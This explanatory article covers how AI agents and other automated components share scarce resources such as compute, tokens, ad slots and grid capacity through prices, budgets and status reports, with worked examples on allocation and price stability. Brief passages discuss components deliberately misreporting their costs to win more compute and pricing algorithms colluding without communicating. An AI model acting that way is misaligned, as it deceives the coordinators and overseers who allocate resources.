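# How AI components respond to shared prices, budgets and limits under decentralised oversight

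## Components, shared constraints and the signals between them

Many AI systems consist of several programs that have separate tasks but share a scarce resource, such as processor time, money, electricity or places in a queue. A master program can decide every step for all of them, or the system can send them all information about the resource, such as its price or how much is left, and let each decide how much to use. Markets have always worked roughly in the second way, and engineers have borrowed the idea for communication networks and power grids. Programs built on language models, usually called agents, are beginning to make the same kind of decision.

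The resource agents share is often tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure and bill a language model's work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27.0 trillion in March 2026. Some of that growth may come from customers moving to OpenRouter from other services, but that alone probably doesn't explain a nearly 68-fold rise in fifteen months.

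Nobody directs the individual steps in such a system, so its operators need another reason to expect it to behave well. The strength of that reason depends on what information the programs receive about the scarce resource and what information only they have.

### Who knows what

A *component* is an AI subsystem that chooses its own actions towards a local objective, within limits that someone else has set. A designer specifies the objective, but the trained system may pursue a slightly different one. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI agents optimise but warn that nobody can be sure what they optimise. A *shared constraint* is a limit on the components' combined use of a resource. The *coordinator*, which may be a person, a program or a rule, decides what information the components receive about that limit, called the *constraint signal*. In some schemes,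 the coordinator also allocates the resource.

Each component also has information that the coordinator lacks. Its *local state* consists of its costs, its needs, the length of its queue and its chance of success, and anything it tells the coordinator about these, true or false, is a *report*. Agents built on language models have local state almost by construction. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that such an agent works from a window of text its supervisor has not seen, that its parameters are very hard to interpret, and that the supervisor sees only part of its reasoning or none of it.

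An *overseer* is anyone who checks what components do or report. There may be several overseers, each with a partial view. Oversight is *decentralised* when no single party sees every component's state, costs and actions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think decentralised oversight is likely wherever agents answer to different users and organisations.

A small example makes these terms concrete. Three components share 12 units of compute per round. To a component that gets x of them, they are worth

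a·x − x²/2,

where a is 10 for component 1, 8 for component 2 and 6 for component 3, and worth is in the same currency as any price. The x²/2 makes each further unit worth less than the one before: a component that already has x units values a little more compute at a − x per unit. Four units are worth 40 − 8 = 32 to component 1 and 24 − 8 = 16 to component 3. If compute were free and unlimited, each component would keep taking it until more was worth nothing, which happens at x = a. Together they would take 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 units, twice what there is.

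The 12 units are the shared constraint. Each value of a is local state, available to its own component but hidden from the coordinator. If component 1 sends the coordinator a value of 13 for its a, that message is a false report. The problem is to divide the 12 units well when the coordinator lacks the three values of a, on which a good division depends.

### Free choice within outside limits

Components of this kind are semi-autonomous, meaning they choose their own actions within limits that someone else sets. *How the agent loop works*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an ordinary case, in which developers use the company's software kit to build agents on its Claude models. The model decides which tool to call next, for instance to run a test or edit a file. The developer decides which calls may execute, how many rounds of tool use the agent gets and how much money it may spend.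 When a permission rule blocks a call, the model receives a rejection and typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

The spending limit is also a small-scale shared constraint. A Claude agent can start subagents for parts of a job, and their spending counts towards the same total. Once the total reaches the limit, no new subagent can start, and the software stops any that are still running in the background. These limits apply only if the developer sets them.

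*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which a coordinating program compares the actions that several robot arms propose and blocks those that clash. The program sends each blocked arm a short instruction, either to give way and stop or to wait. Neither instruction specifies what the arm should do instead, and an arm that has given way may back off or choose another action.

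The freedom this leaves components varies. A limit can be so tight that it permits only one action, or none, and then the component has no real choice.

### Prices, budgets and status reports

Constraint signals come in three kinds. A price sets the charge for one more unit of the resource, a budget limits how much a component may use, and a status report shows how much of the resource is in use. In the example, the coordinator could announce a charge per unit of compute, allow each component four units, or announce that nine of the twelve units were in use last round.

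Online advertising has used prices for years, with software doing the buying. An *autobidder* is a program that bids in advertising auctions for an advertiser, within a stated budget or target return. The advertiser now sets a goal and some limits rather than a bid for each set of search terms, and the program predicts how likely a click or a sale is and sets a separate bid for each advertising opportunity accordingly. Google's version, *Smart Bidding*, sets bids "in each and every auction". *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual limits as a budget, which caps total payments, and a return on spend, which requires the total value of the advertisements won to be at least some multiple of their cost.

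The shared constraint here is the supply of advertising slots. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes thousands of advertisers competing for them at once. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, so the price each autobidder faces is set by the other bidders. The auction rule serves as the coordinator, and no official sets the price.

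An autobidder's own arithmetic can be short. Take one that maximises value minus payment under a budget, in auctions where a bidder without a budget would do best to bid its true value. Aggarwal and colleagues give its bid as

b = v / (1 + α),

where v is what the place is worth to the advertiser and α measures how tight the budget is. At α = 0 the program bids the full value, and at α = 1 it bids half. The right α depends on auctions that have not happened yet, so the program has to feel its way. With a budget of $100 for 1,000 auctions it can afford 10 cents per auction on average. After paying more than that it raises α and bids lower, and after paying less it does the reverse. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls the general pattern, one multiplier applied to every true value, uniform bidding. It stops being optimal in first-price auctions, where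 winners pay their own bids; Google moved its advertising exchange to that format in 2019.

The number α is a sort of price that the program puts on its own remaining money. The program therefore responds to both a budget from the advertiser and a price from the market, and real systems often combine signals like this.

Token limits on coding agents are the clearest example of a budget, and they also show that setting a limit is different from telling the agent about it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately while agents repaired short faulty Python programs. Some agents had a cap that ended the run but were not told about it. Some saw the sentence "This task has a total budget of {cap} tokens", with the number filled in, but had no cap. Others had both or neither. Another group had the cap plus an irrelevant sentence of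 the same length, to control for the effect of adding words.

In the main comparison, with 136 tasks, four runs of each and a cap of 1,532 tokens, agents with neither a cap nor an announcement succeeded in 73.5% of runs. The silent cap lowered that to 53.5% and cut average use from about 10,000 tokens per run to 630. Announcing the cap made little difference. Agents that knew of it succeeded in 57.9% of runs, against 60.7% for those that had read the irrelevant sentence, a difference well within the noise. The main model was an open one with 30 billion parameters, and the cap allowed about two attempts, which left little to plan. A stronger model on a long job might make more use of knowing the cap. There is much less doubt about the effect of the cap itself. Setting a sensible cap is not trivial. The rule that Nabi and colleagues first planned to use gave seven of eleven trial tasks a medium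 cap too small for a single call to the model.

Commercial products also separate the limit from the signal that reports it. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer gives Claude a token total for a whole job, and the model receives a running countdown. The documentation calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting enforces a limit on each request, cutting off the output when the limit is reached.

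*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment on status reports with two simulated servers. Sixteen language-model agents each had one job and four rounds to get it processed. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds, then came back with capacity for six. If too many jobs arrived at a server, a lottery decided which ones it processed. All the agents read the same capacity report, which described the servers as they had been two rounds earlier, so it still listed A's capacity as zero in both rounds after A recovered.

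That report was accurate about the past but little help with the decision at hand. In one version of the test, agents running on Luna, a model from OpenAI, missed 60.9% of their deadlines. Adding 69 words of instruction, which explained that A might start out unavailable and recover once, cut this to 6.8%, even though the added text didn't say when A would recover or advise the agents to try it. A reminder of similar length about rules the agents already had cut it only to 51.6%. A status report seems to be of little use to a component that does not know how the resource behaves between reports.

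The three signals also differ in how much control they give the coordinator over total use. If the coordinator enforces budgets that add up to 12 units, use cannot exceed 12, but some units may go to a component with little use for them while another runs short. Under a price, total use depends on how the components respond, and the coordinator learns only afterwards whether it set the price well. Total use is even less certain under a status report, because each component must predict how the others will respond to the same report.

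### Two neighbouring arrangements

A central orchestrator decides which component does what. Rauba and colleagues define a delegated system in which a supervising agent splits a task into subtasks, assigns each one to a sub-agent and combines the outputs into a single result. At the extreme, the supervisor assigns every step and leaves the sub-agents nothing to decide. A coordinator that sends out a price or a status report assigns nothing, and it can work without the detailed knowledge of each component that good assignments would need. In practice the two can overlap, since the subagents that share Anthropic's spending cap also receive their tasks from the agent that started them.

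The other neighbouring case is a team whose members all receive one common reward. This mostly removes conflicts of interest, and with them the reason to send false reports, because a member that exaggerates its needs shares whatever loss this causes the team. In the server experiment, by contrast, each agent was instructed to complete its own job and had no group goal. A common goal does not make coordination easy, though. Ezaki and colleagues recall an earlier experiment of theirs in which agents shared a collective loss and only a target share of them was supposed to take part. When given a shared identifier, the reasoning models all made the same choice instead of splitting.

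### Five questions inside "predictable"

Calling a system of components predictable can mean at least five things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

One question is whether a good allocation exists. In the example, this would require a division of the 12 units that makes the most of them, and a signal under which each component would choose its own part of that division without being told to. Economists call a state an equilibrium if no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. For autobidders, Aggarwal and colleagues list the questions of whether an equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether anyone can compute it efficiently.

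They then ask separately whether bidders converge to it. This matters because a proof that the right price exists is no help if the system never reaches it. The components might circle a good allocation forever, or settle on a worse one. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which even simple autobidding rules failed to settle and kept returning to nearly the same patterns.

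The example assumes that component 1 knows its own costs (its a is 10), but a language-model agent may have only a rough idea of what the rest of its job will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading agents estimate, as they worked, how much more they would need. Strong agents were not reliably good at this, and the correlation between ability at the task and ability to estimate was about 0.35. Such mistakes can affect the price. Hadfield and Koh argue that errors by AI buyers do not harm prices in a large market if the errors are independent and average out to zero. If the errors all lean the same way, prices may no longer carry knowledge scattered among many people, which is what the economist Friedrich Hayek valued them for.

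A component *misreports* its costs when it reports something other than what it believes because doing so benefits it. For example, component 1 might report that its a is 13 when the true value is 10. If it believes the value is 13, the report is an honest error that a better estimate would correct. If it knows the value is 10 and reports 13 to get more compute, a better estimate won't help, and the coordinator has to change what the component gains by misreporting.

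Finally, most guarantees about prices assume that each component decides alone. *Collusion* is joint behaviour by which components gain at the expense of the system's objective, and it can happen without communication. Hadfield and Koh review laboratory and market studies in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level. One suggested explanation is that the algorithms experiment too little while they learn and drop competitive strategies too early. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that components are competing just because they exchange no messages.

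## How one price can divide a shared resource

A coordinator can divide a shared resource well by setting a single price, even if it never learns what each component would do with its share. This method, called *dual decomposition*, splits one joint optimisation into several local ones linked only by the price. The mathematics is short and exact, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real components.

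### From a joint problem to a price

Someone who knew all three values of a in the example could solve the whole problem at once. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the units that go to each component, the aim is to make the total value

(10x₁ − x₁²/2) + (8x₂ − x₂²/2) + (6x₃ − x₃²/2)

as large as possible while x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at most 12. Each bracket concerns one component only. The limit is all that connects them, since a unit for component 1 is a unit fewer for the others.

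The next step replaces the limit with a charge. Subtract p for every unit of use above 12, and add p for every unit left over:

L = total value − p(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 12).

Mathematicians call this expression the Lagrangian. Spreading the charge over the three brackets gives

L = (10x₁ − x₁²/2 − px₁) + (8x₂ − x₂²/2 − px₂) + (6x₃ − x₃²/2 − px₃) + 12p.

For any fixed p, the last term is a constant, and each bracket contains only one component's use, its own a and the price. Maximising L therefore takes three separate calculations, and each component can do its own. Component 1 adds units until the value of the next one falls to the price, when 10 − x₁ = p, so it requests 10 − p units. The others request 8 − p and 6 − p. A component whose a is below the price requests nothing.

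The components' total demand is 24 − 3p units, which equals 12 when the price p is 4. At that price they receive 6, 4 and 2 units, worth 42, 24 and 10, for a total value of 76. Giving each component four units would produce a total value of 72.

The Lagrangian also shows that no division within the limit can have a total value above 76. Any such division uses at most 12, so L is at least as large as its total value. The largest L that the components can reach at a given price is therefore a ceiling on the total value of any permitted division. At a price of 4, the components' values minus the price of their use are 18, 8 and 2. These add up to 28, and the term 12p adds 48, so the ceiling is 76, which the allocation reaches. At a price of 3 or 5, the ceiling would be 77.5, which is valid but less informative. Finding the price with the lowest ceiling is the "dual" problem that gives the method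 its name.

The price also measures what extra capacity is worth. Increasing capacity from 12 to 12.1 units raises the best total value by almost exactly 0.4, or 4 per unit. Adding a full unit raises it by slightly less than 4, about 3.83, because the price falls as capacity grows. An operator who can rent another unit for 3 would gain by doing so. A capacity of 24 units or more would meet all demand, so the right price would be zero.

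### Hayek's argument, and an objection

The coordinator can reach the price of 4 without knowing any value of a, for instance by raising the price while demand exceeds 12 and lowering it while demand is below 12. Hayek valued market prices for much the same reason. He argued that the scattered knowledge a good plan needs soon goes out of date, and that a price lets the people who have this knowledge act before any central office could collect it.

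Suppose component 1 in the example has less work than usual, so its a falls to 9, while component 3 has more, so its a rises to 7. The right price is still 4, and the coordinator does not need to detect the change. The components now take 5, 4 and 3 units, for a total value of 73. If the coordinator had fixed the old amounts of 6, 4 and 2, the total would have been 72.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), doubted that this is a general advantage. He argued that setting the right price in advance takes, in principle, the same information as setting the right quantities. That is a little too strong for the example, where the coordinator can find the price from the sum of the three values of a but needs each value separately to set quotas. But the coordinator does need the sum. If every a rises by 1 and the price stays at 4, the components ask for 15 units. Hayek's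 argument therefore works much better when needs move from one component to another than when they all rise together.

### What the calculation assumes

The values in the example are concave, meaning that each further unit adds less value than the one before. A component that must load a large model into memory before it can do any work breaks this assumption, because its first few units add no value and the next ones add a lot. It requests either a large amount or none, and its demand jumps from one to the other at some price. Weitzman notes that without this kind of assumption, there may be no price that produces the level of output a planner wants.

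The resource must also be divisible, because otherwise there may be no price at which demand equals supply. Suppose three units are available and two jobs each need exactly two, with each job worth 10 if it runs and nothing otherwise. Each job is worth running only if the price per unit is at most 5. Below 5, total demand is four units, one more than is available, and above 5 it is zero. At exactly 5, running and not running are equally good for each job, so the coordinator could choose one by lottery, but one unit would stay idle while still carrying a price of 5.

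Only one job can run, so the best possible value is 10. The ceiling from the Lagrangian is

2 × max(0, 10 − 2p) + 3p,

and its lowest value, at p = 5, is 15. That would be the value of running a job and a half. The difference of 5 between the ceiling and the best real outcome is called the duality gap, and adjusting the price more cleverly cannot remove it.

This failure is less damaging than it looks. If the second job were worth 9 instead of 10, a price of 4.80 would admit only the first job, which is the best choice available, although one unit would still sit idle at a positive price. The loss also becomes negligible at larger scale. With 2,000 identical jobs and 3,001 units, the best schedule runs 1,500 jobs for a value of 15,000, which is still only 5 below the ceiling of 15,005. Indivisibility is mainly a problem for systems with a few large jobs, and a coordinator with two jobs to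 place can choose one directly.

Components must also be *price-takers*, meaning that each treats the price as unaffected by its own behaviour. The thesis *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* examines mechanisms that set one price to balance supply and demand, all of which are fully efficient if participants do not anticipate their own effect on that price. In the example, Component 1 uses half the supply, so it could easily notice that asking for less lowers the price.

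Each component must also solve its own problem correctly, which was a safe assumption when engineers wrote the local programs by hand and tested them. In *OptiLoop*, Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026) had language models write such programs from plain descriptions of planning problems. A generated program could run and return plans that looked valid while leaving out a cost, or while requesting more of something when it should have requested less. One such mistake can make the price ineffective. If component 3's program had a sign wrong and requested 6 + p units, total demand would never drop below 16, so no price could bring it down to 12.

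Xu and colleagues found that testing a program on its own missed many of these faults. Their system also has each program exchange proposals with a trusted partner for a few rounds, then repairs the program if its responses look wrong. On 40 test scenarios, this raised the rate at which programs matched the correct local objective from 66.0% to 93.0%, and cut the average gap in the joint objective from 7.6% to 2.0%. The partner and the coordination rule stayed the same throughout, so these results are weak evidence of how the repaired programs would perform with other partners. Still, the test takes little effort, and it seems sensible to check that a component buys less when the price rises before connecting it to anything important.

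Finally, components must affect one another only through the resource that carries the price. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency*, study problems where this condition fails, such as when several suppliers send goods along the same roads and each supplier's costs depend on the traffic the others create. For an example with compute, suppose every unit that component 1 uses slows component 2 down, at a cost of 1 to component 2. At a price of 4, component 1 still takes 6 units, because component 2 bears that cost, and the total value falls from 76 to 70. The best division now gives component 1 only 5⅓ units, for a total value of 70⅓. The coordinator can't reach this division with a single price, because it would have to charge component 1 about 4.67 per unit and the others about 3.67.

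The derivation also assumes that each component can pay for whatever is worth its price, but many agents have spending limits. If component 1 may spend only 12, it can't afford six units at 4. The price that balances supply and demand drops to 3, the components take 4, 5 and 3 units, and total value is 73. Demand matches supply and every component is doing the best it can within its budget, yet some compute has gone to components that value it less. When budgets bind, a balanced market doesn't guarantee a good allocation, and whoever sets the budgets partly determines how the compute is allocated.

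### When a fixed quota does better

A coordinator that can enforce quotas doesn't need a price. If it knew everything, it could announce a price of 4 or set quotas of 6, 4 and 2 units, with the same result. Weitzman asked which method works better when the coordinator has to commit before it knows the facts.

He considered a planner who wants some amount q of a good. Producing it costs C(q) and brings benefits B(q), and the planner is unsure of the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. The good can be the absence of something harmful, and Weitzman suggests clean air as a case. Spare computing capacity fits the same description. Components give something up when they leave compute unused, and everyone benefits when the system is not overloaded. If marginal costs and benefits change at a steady rate near the planned amount, the expected advantage of a price over a quota is

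Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of marginal cost. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as q grows, and B″, which is negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. The price does better if Δ is positive, and the quota does better if Δ is negative. Which one does better depends on whether marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises. More uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two but doesn't change which is better. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

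The formula is easier to see at work in the example. Suppose 12 units is now a comfortable level of use instead of a physical limit. At 12, one more unit does harm worth 4, and this marginal harm rises by h with each further unit. The coordinator's estimate of every a is wrong by 1, always in the same direction for all three components, and too high as often as too low. With quotas, use stays at 12. With a price of 4, it comes out at 15 or 9. On average, the price is better than the quotas by

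1.5 − 4.5h.

If harm rises slowly, say with h at 0.1, the price does better than the quota by 1.05 per round, because it lets components use more when compute is worth more to them. If h is 1, the price does worse by 3, because the harm from occasional heavy use outweighs that gain. A server that crashes at the thirteenth unit has an enormous h, so a quota is clearly better there. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would find the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up, which would be disastrous.

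Prices do better when the coordinator's errors about different components are independent. Some components then use more than expected while others use less, so the total varies less, and the price still directs compute to the components that need it most. In the example, independent errors of the same size change the advantage of the price to 1.5 − 1.5h. With h at 0.5, quotas are better by 0.75 if the errors are shared, and the price is better by 0.75 if they are independent. Weitzman proves a general version of this result for many producers. The choice between a price and quotas for a group of AI components therefore depends a good deal on whether their needs rise and fall together.

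Several coordinators may each have to choose between a price and a quota, as governments do when pollution crosses borders. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, finds that each can still use the original rule to choose, if their uncertainties are independent.

Weitzman also had a practical reason for doubt, which was that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting their divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a limited scale about ten years before he wrote, and both went back to ordinary planning. He concluded that the price system "does not itself pass the market test" as a way of running an organisation from the inside. He allowed that firms may be special, because their divisions often affect one another in ways that prices miss, or because larger operations are cheaper per unit. Both conditions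 violate the assumptions above, and components that work on parts of one job could easily share them. One of his cases is a factory short of a special ball bearing, which leaves all the later stages of production idle. A chain of agents in which each waits for the previous one's output would be in much the same position.

His analysis applies to a price that stays in force for a while. He wrote that the comparison would no longer matter if planners could revise the price continually and producers responded at once. No real system is that fast, but software can change a price within seconds, which a ministry in 1974 could not. Systems that use prices successfully tend to revise them often.

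### Prices on the Internet

Computers that send data over the Internet share its links, and no central office decides how fast each may send. Their software follows the rules of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) and slows down when it detects congestion. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) showed in *Rate control in communication networks* that large families of such rules are stable around the solution of a joint optimisation problem. The solution is *proportionally fair*, meaning that if the senders moved to any other feasible set of speeds, their percentage losses would add up to at least as much as their percentage gains. In one family of rules, the network calculates explicit prices for its links.

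*Understanding TCP Vegas* (Low, Peterson and Wang, 2000) describes this mechanism in a version of TCP from 1994. A Vegas sender compares the speed it would get on an empty path with its actual speed. If the difference is below a set threshold, the sender allows itself one more packet in transit during the next round trip, and if the difference is above the threshold, one fewer. Queueing delay, the time packets spend waiting in queues, acts as an implicit price. When senders exceed a link's capacity, its queue and the delay grow, and when they use less than its capacity, both shrink. Each sender aims for a speed inversely proportional to the total queueing delay along its path, so if the delay doubles, the target speed halves.

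Low and colleagues proved that the speeds such senders settle at are the best possible if the value of a connection is a constant times the logarithm of its speed. At those speeds, the delay at each link equals the extra value that a little more capacity there would bring, just as the price of 4 did in the example. But Low and colleagues got the logarithm by starting with the algorithm's rule and working out which values it would maximise, not from anything users had asked for. The algorithm would treat someone on a video call the same as someone backing up files, though they may value speed quite differently.

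The signal also fails if a router can't hold a long enough queue, because the delay then never grows enough to slow senders down sufficiently. Packets go missing, and Vegas falls back on the behaviour of an older version called Reno, which speeds up until it loses data. *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003) argues that Reno fits the general picture too, with measures of congestion again acting as prices. The theory has also influenced later designs. The University of Cambridge's *Design and optimization of communication networks*, written to document the effects of Kelly's research, includes a statement from a Microsoft researcher that the research was fundamental to Multipath TCP, a version that sends data over several routes at once and that Apple included in its phone software in 2013.

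A price works unusually well for congestion control because a sender can choose almost any speed, most senders are tiny compared with the links they share, and their software simply follows the rule. A language-model agent that buys compute for a few large jobs may meet none of these conditions.

### Markets inside programs and power grids

Michael Wellman's *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) used prices deliberately, whereas theorists recognised them in congestion control only after close study. His system, Walras, let a programmer set up an artificial economy of computational agents, then calculated the prices at which supply and demand matched. The resulting trades determined what each agent did. Wellman applied Walras to moving several kinds of goods through a shared network and found that a carefully designed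 market could allocate the network efficiently. He also pointed out that economic theory can help people understand how such a system behaves.

Utilities have since tried the idea with physical equipment. In *transactive energy*, devices such as thermostats, water heaters and car chargers bid for electricity in a market that sets a new price every few minutes, and then respond to that price. A water heater with a cold tank might bid more than one that has just finished heating. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who worked on an early trial, distinguishes two designs in her newsletter Knowledge Problem. In "prices to devices", an operator calculates a price from past costs and forecasts, or takes one from a wholesale market, and sends it to the devices. In "prices from devices", the devices bid first and their bids determine the market price.

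The early trial, on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, used the second design. Grist's *A smarter thriftier grid* reports that it ran for a year and included 112 homes, three on-site generation units and municipal water pumps, all with automated equipment that could respond to price signals. The trial also included heating and cooling in commercial buildings, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL GridWise* (2007). The shared constraint was the capacity of a feeder, the local line that brings power to customers. The market set a new price every five minutes.

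Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2008), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, concluded that price was an effective way to manage congestion on the grid. Five-minute price signals shifted electricity use to other times, and peak demand on the feeder fell. The market kept use within the feeder's limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. Kiesling puts the reduction in peak demand at 15 to 17% for households on the real-time price contract, and says they saved 27% on their bills. She co-wrote the trial's report, so hers is not an outside assessment. The trial came close to meeting the theory's conditions, since each home was small compared with the feeder and its equipment responded automatically.

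Setting a price from devices' bids avoids much of the risk that worried Weitzman. The operator starts from the limit and uses the bids to look for a price that keeps total demand within it, rather than guessing a price and then discovering how much everyone uses. In the example, the coordinator would collect each component's demand at every possible price and choose the price at which total demand is 12. An error in its own estimate of the components' needs would no longer push use over the limit. But the coordinator would depend on the bids, which components can get wrong or distort.

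## Whether the price settles

When a coordinator looks for the right price, which is 4, by trial and error, the price may settle at 4, keep moving above and below it, or swing further and further away. The outcome depends on how strongly the coordinator reacts, how old its information is and how the participants affect one another.

### How far to move the price

Suppose the coordinator changes the price each round by γ times excess demand, meaning the number of units requested beyond 12. Total demand at price p is 24 − 3p, so

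next price = p + γ(12 − 3p).

Subtracting 4 from both sides gives

next error = (1 − 3γ) × error,

where the error is the difference between the price and 4. The price settles if 1 − 3γ lies between −1 and 1, so γ must be above 0 and below 2/3. From a starting price of 3, three values of γ give these prices:

| Round | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 5.10 |
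| 2 | 3.84 | 3.36 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 4.51 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 3.59 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 4.33 | 5.61 |

With γ at 0.6, the price overshoots each round, but by less and less. With γ at 0.7, the error grows by a tenth each round. It stops growing only because component 3 requests nothing once the price passes 6, which makes total requests less sensitive to price. The price ends up alternating between 1.50 and 6.75, and total requests alternate between 19.5 and 4.5 units.

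Those requests average exactly 12, because excess and shortfall must balance out if the price keeps returning to the same value. An overseer who checked only average demand would therefore miss that the system is overloaded every other round.

The safe range shrinks as components are added. With n components like these, the error is multiplied by 1 − nγ, so the limit on γ is 2/n. A γ of 0.2 works well for three components. With thirty of them and ten times the capacity, the same γ makes the error five times larger each round, and the limit is 1/15. Dividing excess demand by the number of components would fix this, if the coordinator knows how many there are and how strongly they respond. (Components can also crowd onto a resource within a single round, which no choice of γ prevents.)

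Old information has a similar effect. At a γ of 1/3 the price reaches 4 in one step, because 1 − 3γ is zero. But if the coordinator's figure for excess demand is one round old, the same γ never settles. After two rounds at 3, the price goes to 4, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, then repeats. The error now follows

e(t+1) = e(t) − 3γ·e(t−1),

and it dies out only if 3γ is below 1. One round's delay therefore halves the limit on γ, from 2/3 to 1/3. With information two rounds old, like the capacity reports in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, the limit drops to about 0.21.

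Electricity prices can also fail to settle. Suppose a utility sets the price for each five-minute period at the cost of generating the last unit of power in the previous period. Demand falls by s units when the price rises by 1, and the cost of the last unit rises by k for each extra unit of demand. A high price cuts demand, which lowers the next price, which raises demand again. The gap between the price and its equilibrium level is multiplied by −ks each period, so the swings die out only if ks is below 1.

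Customers who hardly notice the price keep s small. Automatic thermostats and car chargers make it larger, so equipment meant to help the grid could destabilise it. *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012) analyses a fuller model and finds that volatility can rise with the ratio of consumers' responsiveness to producers', which is ks in the simple model. The Olympic Peninsula trial avoided this loop because its devices bid before the market set each price.

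### Scarf's circle

With several prices, a cycle can persist even if the steps are tiny and the information is perfect. Herbert Scarf (1960) gave the classic case in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*. His economy has three goods and three participants, which could be AI components trading computing resources:

- Component A owns one unit of processor time and needs equal amounts of processor time and memory.
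- Component B owns one unit of memory and needs equal amounts of memory and bandwidth.
- Component C owns one unit of bandwidth and needs equal amounts of bandwidth and processor time.

Each component sells what it owns at the current price and spends all the proceeds on the two goods it needs. Supply equals demand when the three prices are equal, and each component then gets half a unit of each good it needs.

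If each price changes smoothly, at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, two quantities stay constant: the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices. The sum is constant because participants spend exactly what they earn, and the product is constant because of the demands Scarf chose. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal, so a market that starts with unequal prices never reaches equal ones. For example, prices that start at 1.2, 1 and 0.8 have a product of 0.96, while equal prices with the same sum of squares would have a product of about 1.04. The prices keep going round a closed loop. If they change in separate steps, a small loop around the equilibrium gets wider.

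Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that such cycles cannot happen if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one price never reduces demand for another good. Scarf's economy does not meet this condition, because when the price of memory rises, component A buys less processor time as well as less memory.

The compute example avoids price cycles for a different reason. Its components value compute in the same currency as the price, and they can always afford what they want, even when the price changes. The ceiling from the Lagrangian then keeps falling as long as the price moves smoothly in the direction of excess demand. The price can't cycle, because returning to an earlier price would raise the ceiling back to its earlier level. The argument also covers several resources at once, even if components need them in fixed proportions. It fails when components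 pay for one resource by selling another, or when their budgets bind.

### How autobidders chase a target

That argument doesn't apply to autobidders, because they work under spending limits. Researchers have studied their price dynamics more closely than those of any other AI component. An autobidder with a target return adjusts its bids much as one with a budget does, but it may have to bid more than a slot is worth.

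*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an autobidder that must win at least as much value as it pays. If it bids its true values, it wins two slots worth 8 in total and pays 7. If it bids 7/6 of its values, it also wins a third slot, and its total value and total payment are both 15. The surplus on the first two slots covers the loss on the third. The autobidder therefore multiplies all its values by a common factor, which it raises while there is surplus left and lowers when payments exceed value.

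If the multiplier stays within fixed bounds, this rule meets the target on average over a long period, whether or not the bids settle. Advertisers can check that average, but they can learn little from it about whether the bids are stable, as with the average of 12 units in the compute example. An advertiser might give its autobidder a false budget, but these results all take the limits as given.

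Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two autobidders of this kind always converge if each slot is a tiny part of the market and the multipliers stay bounded, but the outcome may not be good. In an example with two slots, each worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to the other, the total value is 4 if each bidder wins the slot it prefers. This balance is unstable, because once one bidder gets slightly ahead, it buys its preferred slot cheaply and spends the surplus on outbidding its rival for the other. In each of the two stable outcomes, one bidder wins both slots, for a total value of 3.

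Adding a third bidder can stop the bids from settling. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated a ring in which bidder 1's bids set the price for bidder 2, bidder 2's set the price for bidder 3, and bidder 3's set the price for bidder 1. If bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 pays more and has to bid less. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises bidder 1's price and forces it to bid less. The same chain then runs in the opposite direction. Simulations from different starting points all reached the same cycle. A ring of five bidders also cycled, while a ring of four settled with high and low bidders alternating. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the bids kept changing in a pattern that never exactly repeated.

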